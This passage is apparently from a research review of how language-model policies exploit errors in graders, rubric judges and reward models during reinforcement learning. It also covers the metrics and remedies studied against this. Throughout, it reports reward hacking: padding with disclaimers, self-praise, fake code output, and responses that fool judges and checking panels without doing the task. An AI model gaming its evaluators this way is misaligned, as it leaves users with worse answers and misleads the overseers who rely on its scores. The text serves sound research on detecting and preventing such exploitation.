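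The last two errors have the same form, but one held accuracy down and the other destroyed it, because the two words changed the policies' responses in different ways. Policies rewarded for the polite word opened with it and then did the sum more or less properly. Once almost every response contained the word, they earned the same reward and learning stopped. Policies rewarded for the programming word began to write something that looked like code, followed by an invented output, so training reinforced a habit that produces wrong answers.

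Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, which is the average advantage that a perfect grader would give to responses containing it. They then ran 51 more experiments with OLMo, each using a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Training collapsed when the phrase was common at the start and its conditional advantage was negative. It plateaued when the phrase was common and the advantage was positive. Rare phrases with a negative advantage faded.

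Two of the phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but OLMo initially used the first in 12.8 percent of its responses and the second in 5.9 percent. Accuracy ended at 2 percent when the first phrase was the trigger and reached 89 percent when the second was.

For the first phrase, J was about 0.85 at the start, because the grader rejected no right answers and accepted at most about 15 percent of wrong ones. The grader that accepted a random half of wrong answers had a J of 0.5, and OLMo reached 87.4 percent with it. A developer who compared the two graders by J before training would have chosen the wrong one.

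J can still describe such a run at any given moment, but the error rates used to calculate it change during training. When the grader accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50, which brings J close to zero. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting near misses on only one side of the right total. This halved the range of wrong answers the grader accepted, so the grader made fewer errors at first, but the resulting policies were worse, probably because the reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

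Unreliable triggers are harder to exploit. When the programming word earned the reward only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, the policies didn't exploit the error, and training went almost as well as with a perfect grader, probably because a right answer always earned the reward while a wrong answer containing the word earned it only half the time. Another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote the word during training, so the error had no effect on it. Whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the grader. Being large isn't enough to protect a model, since a 32-billion-parameter OLMo showed the same pattern of plateaus and collapse.

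### Systematic errors that the policy can't exploit

False negatives tend to do less damage, because a policy can often find an answer format the grader accepts. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words in a way that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then improved at the math problems. But if a grader rejects every answer in some subject, changing the format doesn't help, and the policy learns nothing in that subject.

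Ordinary false negatives still lower performance. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a policy trained with a rule-based grader scored 51.8 percent, while one trained the same way but with the grader's wrongful rejections corrected scored 54.5 percent.

Some false positives are tied to particular questions, so the model can't learn a general writing habit that triggers them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi examined errors already present in a set of programming tests instead of adding errors artificially. They reported that the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20, and that the false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. Wrong reference answers do more harm, though the loss grows gradually with the share of wrong answers. When researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's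 own mistakes, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points with 10 percent of the answers wrong and by 9.8 with all of them wrong.

Errors also cluster by prompt. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between the grader's errors on eight responses to the same prompt, though some of this may only reflect that certain prompts are hard. Clustering can make an error less harmful, because the policy doesn't change when the grader wrongly rejects all eight responses in a group.

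### Rules mostly reject, judges mostly accept

False positives cause the worst outcomes, so it matters which way a grader tends to err. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates on MATH-500 for two graders. A rule-based grader accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of correct ones, while a language model accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, is about 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the model. Other graders of each type can show the opposite pattern. One reward model accepted only 2.0 percent of bad answers but rejected 39.2 percent of good ones, and a bad response can easily satisfy a rule that checks only a surface property.

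Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared the two kinds of grader before and during training. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, after checking them against human judgments. Over 99 percent of the answers that common rule-based graders accepted were right, but these graders accepted only 86 percent of right answers on average, and 78 percent on a harder set of problems. The graders also accepted a smaller share of right answers from stronger models, because those models solve difficult problems whose answers the rules fail to match.

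Huang and colleagues then had a judge model recheck the answers the rule had rejected. With an unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics tests peaked at 57.3 percent, compared with 55.0 percent with the rule alone.

They next trained the judge on examples of grading, and it became more accurate. Among answers that the rule had rejected, it recognised 62 percent of the correct ones, up from 49, and 73 percent of those it accepted were correct, up from 68. But it was a worse source of reward, and the policy's best score was 55.6 percent. After about 450 steps, the policy's reward rose sharply because the policy had learned to produce worthless responses that the improved judge accepted. GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses got worse, and training eventually collapsed.

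The unmodified judge had similar weaknesses. When Huang and colleagues gave it deliberately worthless answers, it accepted about a quarter of them in some categories. They suspect that the policy was too weak to discover this during training. Ma and colleagues' grader accepted 28.5 percent of such answers in one category; their own comparison had not measured its false positives. Training with xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, showed no sign of exploitation. Gupta and Joshi report that judges sometimes accept empty answers and that in some training runs the policy has collapsed into producing them.

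### Why accuracy beforehand is a weak guide

Developers usually test a grader on a fixed set of responses, but the responses it grades in training change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong model's. It also rejected 49.0 percent of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter. These figures come from comparing different models, without reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi treat the idea that graders with reference answers also become less accurate as the policy improves as a hypothesis, although the fall in recognition that Huang and colleagues found in rule-based graders is consistent with it.

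Measuring a grader's accuracy before training helps rule out very bad graders. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. Lv and colleagues found a lower threshold on open-ended requests for help. They trained policies with reward models that were 65, 75 and 85 percent accurate, then had GPT-4o and human evaluators compare the policies. The policy trained with the 85 percent model had a net advantage of only 4 percent over the one trained with the 75 percent model, but the 65 percent model produced a much worse policy.

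Most of the evidence on grader errors comes from a narrow range of experiments. Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey includes 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. The policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Larger policies might find grader errors that these missed. The results for Llama also suggest that models other than Qwen might tolerate fewer random errors.

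In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks using a range of judges, then had three stronger models evaluate the results. Cheap judges often did about as well as expensive ones, but a judge's agreement with the stronger models before training didn't reliably predict which judge would work best. On the medical tasks, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had almost the same agreement score, about 0.76 out of 1. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma as its judge was among the best on the hard tasks, but the one trained with Qwen3 8B, a copy of its own starting model, scored lower than before training. Plesner and colleagues did not investigate which of the judge's errors caused the drop.

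## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric?

Training against a rubric can go wrong in two ways. The judge may misapply the rubric, for example by accepting "watch out for bleeding" when the warfarin rubric requires a list of signs that need urgent care. Or the rubric may be incomplete, as the warfarin rubric was when it didn't cover the false claim about flushing the drug out with water. A more accurate judge would fix only the first problem.

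In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two failures. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own model-written rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used. Another run used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that costs much more to run.

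A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but had no influence on training. Any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's therefore had to come from how the models applied the rubrics.

Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on about 92 percent of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o mini agreed on 82.9 percent in medicine and 75.8 percent in science. In medicine, it wrongly credited 10.3 percent of criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8 percent. These three medical figures add up to 100, so they are shares of all verdicts and can't be used to calculate J, which depends on separate error rates for met and unmet criteria.

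### When the judge misapplies the rubric

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the training reward rose steeply in both subjects, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues used an *exploitation rate* to measure how much of the policy's progress was false. Every 25 steps, they had the policy answer the same 300 test prompts and listed the criteria that the training judge marked as met now but not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40 percent.

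| Training judge | Subject | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (weak) | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini (weak) | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the runs with the weak judge, the panel rejected most of the new credits. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better on this measure. The rejection rate in medicine again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

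The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at exploiting the judge. If the judge makes some mistakes at random, a few criteria will switch from "not met" to "met" between any two checks. Early in training, these are mixed in with many real improvements. Once the real improvements stop, the mistakes make up most of the new credits, so the rate rises. The weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off, which is better evidence of exploitation, because random mistakes would cancel out over many criteria and would not produce a steady climb.

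The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges' marks with those of medical and science experts, who had marked other models' responses criterion by criterion. The panel members' macro-F1 was between 0.79 and 0.81. GPT-4o mini scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science, but GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.80 in both, within the panel members' range. The experts' marks therefore give little reason to trust the panel over GPT-OSS-120B when the two disagree, and some of the 15 to 28 percent in the table may be the panel's errors.

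Even training with the weak judge made the policy better at meeting the rubrics. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and ended at 0.36. The HealthBench score similarly rose from 21.4 percent to 29.3 percent at step 200, then fell to 27.7 percent by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9 percent and stayed close to that.

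Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types. The examples here are invented to fit the warfarin rubric:

- In 36.0 percent of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the judge settled for some of them. A response might recommend talking to a pharmacist but never mention another painkiller.
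- In 34.6 percent, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied. "Ibuprofen isn't a good choice for you" might pass as a warning about bleeding.
- In 29.4 percent, the judge accepted something related but different, such as a warning that ibuprofen can upset the stomach.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Better judges seem to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

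Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested more directly whether a judge's credit depends on what the response contains. They took 1,000 responses from training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied a particular criterion, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o mini still marked 82.0 percent of the previously credited criteria as met, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini marked 69.8 percent. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure. The rubric requires asking where the patient lives, but the judge gives credit to a reply that only says guidelines differ between regions.

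When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with each of these judges, the training reward rose while the score from three stronger judges declined, a worse result than the plateau in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tests a remedy, also describes policies that learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better responses.

### A warning sign that needs no second judge

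Checking a run with a panel requires three expensive models to grade every test response at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy and the rubric. They add the rubric to the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of the 300 test prompts. These responses approximate what the policy would write if it knew the judge's criteria. A program then calculates the average log probability per token that the policy assigns to each response, with and without the rubric in its instructions. The gap is the average without the rubric minus the average with it. For example, averages of −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it give a gap of −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

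Within each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap also peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, so a developer who stopped training at the gap's peak would have lost little. The training judge's reward could not have been used this way, because it peaked at or near the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so it is unclear how reliable the gap would be as a signal across repeated runs.

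The signal works only if the policy writes good responses when it can see the rubric, which it did. In medicine, the panel scored the untrained policy's responses at 0.75 when the rubric was in its instructions and 0.25 when it wasn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The policy could evidently meet most of the criteria when it saw them, but it had trouble predicting them.

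The gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though the policies were getting worse in ways the rubrics hardly covered.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it judged without seeing the rubric. Mistakes by the training judge can't explain this reversal, because the panel also favoured the trained policy when it applied the rubric.

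The rubric-free judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges' instructions probably account for part of the difference. Judges had to rate a short, fully accurate response above one that lists many items and gets several wrong. The scale for factual correctness also depends on the number of errors, not the share of claims that are wrong, so a long response tends to score lower even if it is equally careful. Counting errors this way is defensible in medicine, where each false statement can do harm, but judges instructed to value thoroughness might have preferred the trained policy more often. The experts only marked individual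 criteria, so no human made these comparisons.

Rubric-free judges preferred the original model to the trained one in all four runs. Training with a stronger judge reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in the best case, science with the stronger judge, the trained model won only 37.6 percent of comparisons.

To explain this, Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to classify 12,956 criteria from their medical rubrics. Criteria for things to include, such as facts, disclaimers and a clear style, had 90.2 percent of the weight. Criteria for things to avoid, such as false statements, had 8.6 percent, and the remaining criteria fitted neither group. This imbalance is understandable, because it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than to foresee every way it could be wrong, misleading or bloated.

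During training, the share of "include" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. A policy can add advice to consult a doctor to almost any medical answer, whether or not the rest of the answer is good. The average response also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

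The link between the rubrics' imbalance and the fall in quality is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through eight stages of training. Responses that met more "include" criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more factual claims (0.44) and to make more false ones (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more mistakes because it said more, without becoming less accurate per claim.

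HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5 percent of the weight on things to avoid, and overall quality on its prompts fell less, from 4.64 to 4.41. The policy had not trained on these rubrics, so their balance can't have affected what it learned, and the smaller fall is not evidence that balanced rubrics do less harm.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence by changing the reward. It used the same model, the same collection of medical rubrics and the same instructions for rubric-free judging. After training with the usual rubric reward, the model won only 10.6 percent of comparisons with its original version. When the reward also depended on how much of the response was necessary and correct, the trained model won 68.0 percent, and it covered about as much of the rubric in much shorter responses. The lack of penalties for unnecessary or incorrect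 content therefore probably caused much of the decline. The size of the improvement is less informative, because the new reward measured nearly the same qualities that the rubric-free judges were instructed to look for.

### Adding a known bias to the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's biases the policy is exploiting or when it started. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a bias on purpose. In its test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores a response against its rubric from 0 to 1, and another adds 0.5 if the response contains a single irrelevant feature. The policy learns from the total, while the researchers record the two scores separately to see when they diverge. Two of the researchers also regraded a sample of responses by hand, and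 their scores differed from the rubric judge's by 0.095 on average.

The experiments tested four features: certain words, warm closing phrases, praise for the response itself, and a fixed three-part format. Each feature was tested on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of prompts with detailed instructions. Qwen3-4B was the policy, and Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The start of exploitation was defined as the point where the bonus had opened a clear gap between the total and the rubric score, and the feature had become common in the highest-scoring responses.

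The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. Wang and colleagues trace the differences between runs to how often the feature appeared in good responses compared with poor ones during the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. They measure this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 when the feature is more common in good responses. For example, if a feature appears in 20 percent of good responses (odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25) and 10 percent of poor ones (odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11), the ratio is 2.25.

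| Feature that earned the bonus | Prompts | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Warm closing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | Step 116 |

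GRPO reinforces everything in a successful response, including features that did not contribute to its success. A feature that often appears in good responses therefore becomes more common along with them, and the policy receives the bonus increasingly often. If the feature appears mostly in poor responses, the rubric score discourages it. Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage measures a similar relationship for arithmetic. A feature's overall frequency also matters. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two unexploited features, warm phrases on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench, were too rare in those settings for the policy to find in time.

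Six runs are too few to confirm such a pattern, and the odds ratio is not very stable. For the three-part format, it was 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. The size of the bonus also affects when exploitation starts. On HealthBench, raising the bonus for certain words from 0.3 to 1.0 made exploitation start at step 70 instead of step 133.

Once exploitation had begun, most of the features spread quickly. The exception was the three-part format, perhaps because it is hard for a small model to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the three-part format 66 percent of the time and each of the others at least 95 percent of the time.

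When the policy exploited a bias in the reward, it lost most or all of the gain it would have made from training. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 percent on HealthBench before training and 47.4 percent after training without an added bias. It scored only 44.4 percent when trained with a bonus for certain words and 43.2 percent with a bonus for warm phrases. Self-praise, the last of the three biases to be exploited, did the most harm, lowering the score to 36.1 percent. It was also the most harmful of the biases exploited on VerInstruct. Its low odds ratio may explain why. If self-praise appeared mostly in poor responses, rewarding it would also have reinforced their other flaws.

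Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent to find the start of exploitation from training logs. The agent can sample responses from any step, run calculations and test hypotheses. It is given the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate score for the bias. The better of two versions came within 16 steps of the reference step in five of the six runs. It was 82 steps late for the three-part format, which spread so gradually that reasonable definitions of the start put it anywhere from step 301 to step 443. A simpler monitor, which examined a fixed sample of steps one at a time, missed three of the six runs.

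Such an agent would cost about five cents a run, but Wang and colleagues evaluated it only on the six runs that contained exploitation, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The biases also left visible patterns in the text, such as a repeated word or a sentence of self-praise. An agent would probably find it harder to notice an increase in a policy's false medical claims.

### When the checking judge is fooled too

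Most of these experiments rely on a stronger judge to expose what the training judge missed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a policy can learn to fool the stronger judge too. Their standard of quality was GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 9, that GPT-OSS-120B gave to responses to general requests. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. They then trained policies with the small judges and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

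When policies were trained with judges that gave their scores immediately, the small judge's scores approached the maximum while GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this. Rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B didn't prevent it either, although they raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

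An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning had almost the same agreement, 89.3, but when it was used to train policies, GPT-OSS-120B's scores for them kept rising along with the small judge's, and rose fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps. From the scores alone, reasoning judges seemed to have solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read the responses and found that the policies had learned to write text that got high scores from judges without doing what the user had asked. The policy based on Llama 3.1 8B did this consistently across the 100 of its responses that they read. GPT-OSS-120B still gave the responses high scores after they rewrote its instructions to warn against this behaviour.

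The same policy also got an undeserved high score from a judge outside the experiment. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline model's, the policy scored 89.6 percent for creative writing. Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2 percent. The policies based on Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark, so the effect doesn't always carry over to a new judge.

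These results make GPT-OSS-120B look less dependable than it did in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. Those runs lasted fewer than 500 steps and used smaller batches than Liu and colleagues did. A longer run might have revealed similar weaknesses, although grading against a rubric is a different task from giving an overall score.

A panel should be harder to fool than a single judge, but its members often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies on pairs of responses where the better one was known. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

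n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar loss with nine judges from seven model families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and each item had labels from 100 people. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. Both studies used fixed examples, and a policy in training might find the shared weaknesses more often than such examples do.

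If a panel makes the same mistake as the training judge, the gap between their scores shrinks and some exploitation goes unnoticed. A small gap is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, though a large gap is still good evidence of a problem.

Gains are still encouraging when outside judges confirm them. *How2Everything* (2026) describes training models to write how-to instructions with a model as the judge. Qwen3-8B gained 10.1 points according to that judge, 8.8 according to GPT-5 and 8.0 according to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so most of the improvement can't come from quirks unique to the training judge. But Liu and colleagues' policy also did well with an outside judge, and they discovered the problem only by reading its responses. That failure was obvious to any reader, whereas a false statement about warfarin in a long, well-organised answer would be obvious only to someone who knows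 the drug.

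## Which remedies reduce grader exploitation?

A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes that a policy can exploit, but it can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues' warning signal only helps developers decide when to stop training. Other remedies change the rubric, narrow what the judge decides, train a critic to argue against the policy, or occasionally use a more trustworthy grader.

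### Scoring on a changing part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of the criteria from each rubric before calculating the reward, always keeping at least three. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares them with each other, and makes a new selection at every step.

Under the warfarin rubric, a concise, correct response scored 12/14, and a longer one that also listed the signs of bleeding scored 14/14. On a training step where dropout removes the criterion about those signs, both score 12/12. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore raises the score only on some steps, while a response that is good in many ways scores well on almost any selection of criteria.

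The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the policy's responses to prompts from a separate benchmark. These are its scores for the largest model:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
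| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Peak scores are similar with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slows the decline that follows. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. A developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout, but finding the peak requires a better judge or some other signal. In medicine, dropping 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

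Removing similar criteria together worked better than removing them independently, probably because a near-duplicate of a removed criterion can keep rewarding the same trick. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the responses instead lowered the late medical score to 27.0 percent, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) reports that balancing groups of criteria reduced exploitation on chat, science and medical tasks, which also suggests that concentrating the reward on a few criteria is risky.

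Dropout corrects neither the judge's verdicts nor the rubric. The false claim about flushing out warfarin still costs nothing, whichever criteria remain.

### Adding what the rubric leaves out

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria to the rubric during training. For each prompt, the method pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini identifies differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. Once duplicates are removed, this adds about eight criteria to a human-written rubric.

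They justify the approach with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training:

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × ‖w_I‖₁

Here g_U is the update a complete rubric would produce, g_R is the update from the existing rubric, and ‖w_I‖₁ is the total weight of the missing criteria. The square root measures how sensitive response probabilities are to changes in the policy's parameters. Adding a missing criterion shrinks the last term and tightens the bound. The derivation assumes the judge marks every criterion correctly, so it applies only to errors caused by missing criteria.

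Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a model compares responses with those of a baseline. Human-written rubrics raised the win rate from 30.0 to 46.4 percent, and the added criteria raised it to 55.0. But judges tend to favour long responses. When the score was corrected for length, the human-written rubrics produced no gain (28.2 to 28.0), and the added criteria raised it to 30.4, a gain of 2.4 points instead of 8.6. The score on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, rose from 36.2 to 38.1 percent.

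These results show somewhat better policies but are only indirect evidence of less exploitation, because Rezaei and colleagues did not compare the training judge with a stronger one as training went on. Some of the new criteria do target familiar problems, such as listing too many items. But because the method looks for differences between responses, it can miss a fault that appears in both. It can also miss a fault that o3-mini doesn't recognise.

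*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in the rubric before training starts. One model writes a response that earns full marks despite a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms that the defect matters. Another model then revises the rubric, and the revision stands only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the response names Paris. The first model adds the claim that Paris is in Asia, and the revised rubric checks that claim too. The process runs for at most seven rounds.

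Yang and colleagues measure a rubric's quality by how often it gives the better of two responses a higher score. Across nine test sets, rubrics that a model wrote directly averaged 70.1 percent, and rubrics revised using responses written to fool them averaged 77.1 percent. The average was only 72.8 percent when the model wrote test responses without trying to fool the rubric, so the deliberate attack accounts for much of the gain. Policies trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. However, the attacker gets only a few attempts per prompt, while a policy in training gets thousands across many prompts and may find gaps that the attacker missed.

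### Penalising known tricks

Developers can write a criterion against a trick they have already seen. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions and noticed it adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to get higher scores from the judge. They added two criteria to every rubric. One ruled out odd additions such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other required a complete last sentence.

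The reward was 1 if a response met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a single line of self-praise could reduce it to 0. In a weighted sum with 20 other criteria, the same line would lower the reward much less. He and colleagues report that the two criteria solved the problem and that removing them brought the tricks back, but they give examples, not counts. The trained model met all the criteria on 58.1 percent of their benchmark, compared with 51.4 percent before training. They had also trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 in F1, so the gain can't be attributed to the two criteria alone.

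Another remedy is to train the judge to resist known tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained a judge to reject strings of text that had fooled it. The average number of false positives during GRPO fell from 655 to 42 over ten runs, and none of the earlier collapses recurred. A new search then found other strings that the improved judges accepted between 8.75 and 31 percent of the time. Both kinds of penalty work only on tricks that someone has already found.

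### Giving the judge less to decide

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei gave part of the judge's work to a program. They trained an image-reading version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on visual questions, each with its own rubric.

When a criterion concerns a specific value, such as a number or a time, a language model only extracts that value from the response, and a program compares it with the target. In the sodium bicarbonate rubric, for example, a model could extract the recommended dose and a program could compare it with 150. A judge still marks the criteria that need interpretation.

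The model that extracts the value is never given the target, because it might otherwise report the right answer when the response doesn't contain it. It isn't given the image either, because it might work out the answer itself. To test these precautions, the researchers wrote 1,000 bad responses of four kinds. Of the two hardest kinds, one reasoned towards an answer without giving it, and the other was written to fool the grader.

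| Grading method | Ordinary responses: accuracy | No final answer: wrongly accepted | Deliberate attack: wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| No program check | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| Target visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changes, so a standard test would have missed the benefit. But the full method still accepts 18 percent of the attacks, and the test used fixed responses rather than ones a policy discovered in training. Policies trained with the method averaged 77.7 to 78.2 percent on 15 image benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 percent for policies rewarded only for the final answer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of rubrics that other models write.

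Many criteria in open-ended advice have no value to extract. For these, Fan and Yoon have the judge score whether the response meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports that content, then use the lowest score as the credit. A reply with no question about where the patient lives should score 0 for content, so it would get no credit even if it seemed to meet the criterion. Another score, for the whole response, caps the reward if the response's claims lack support. A judge able to recognise that the claim about flushing out warfarin was false could therefore penalise it without a dedicated criterion.

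But the same judge gives all three scores and may repeat its mistake in each. As a separate check, a small model answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's response, which tests whether the response contains the necessary facts. Fan and Yoon also clarify vague criteria between stages of training, for instance by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Together, these changes raised scores on HealthBench-Hard by 2.5 to 3.2 points over ordinary rubric training, but the figures don't show which of them helped.

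### Training a critic to argue back

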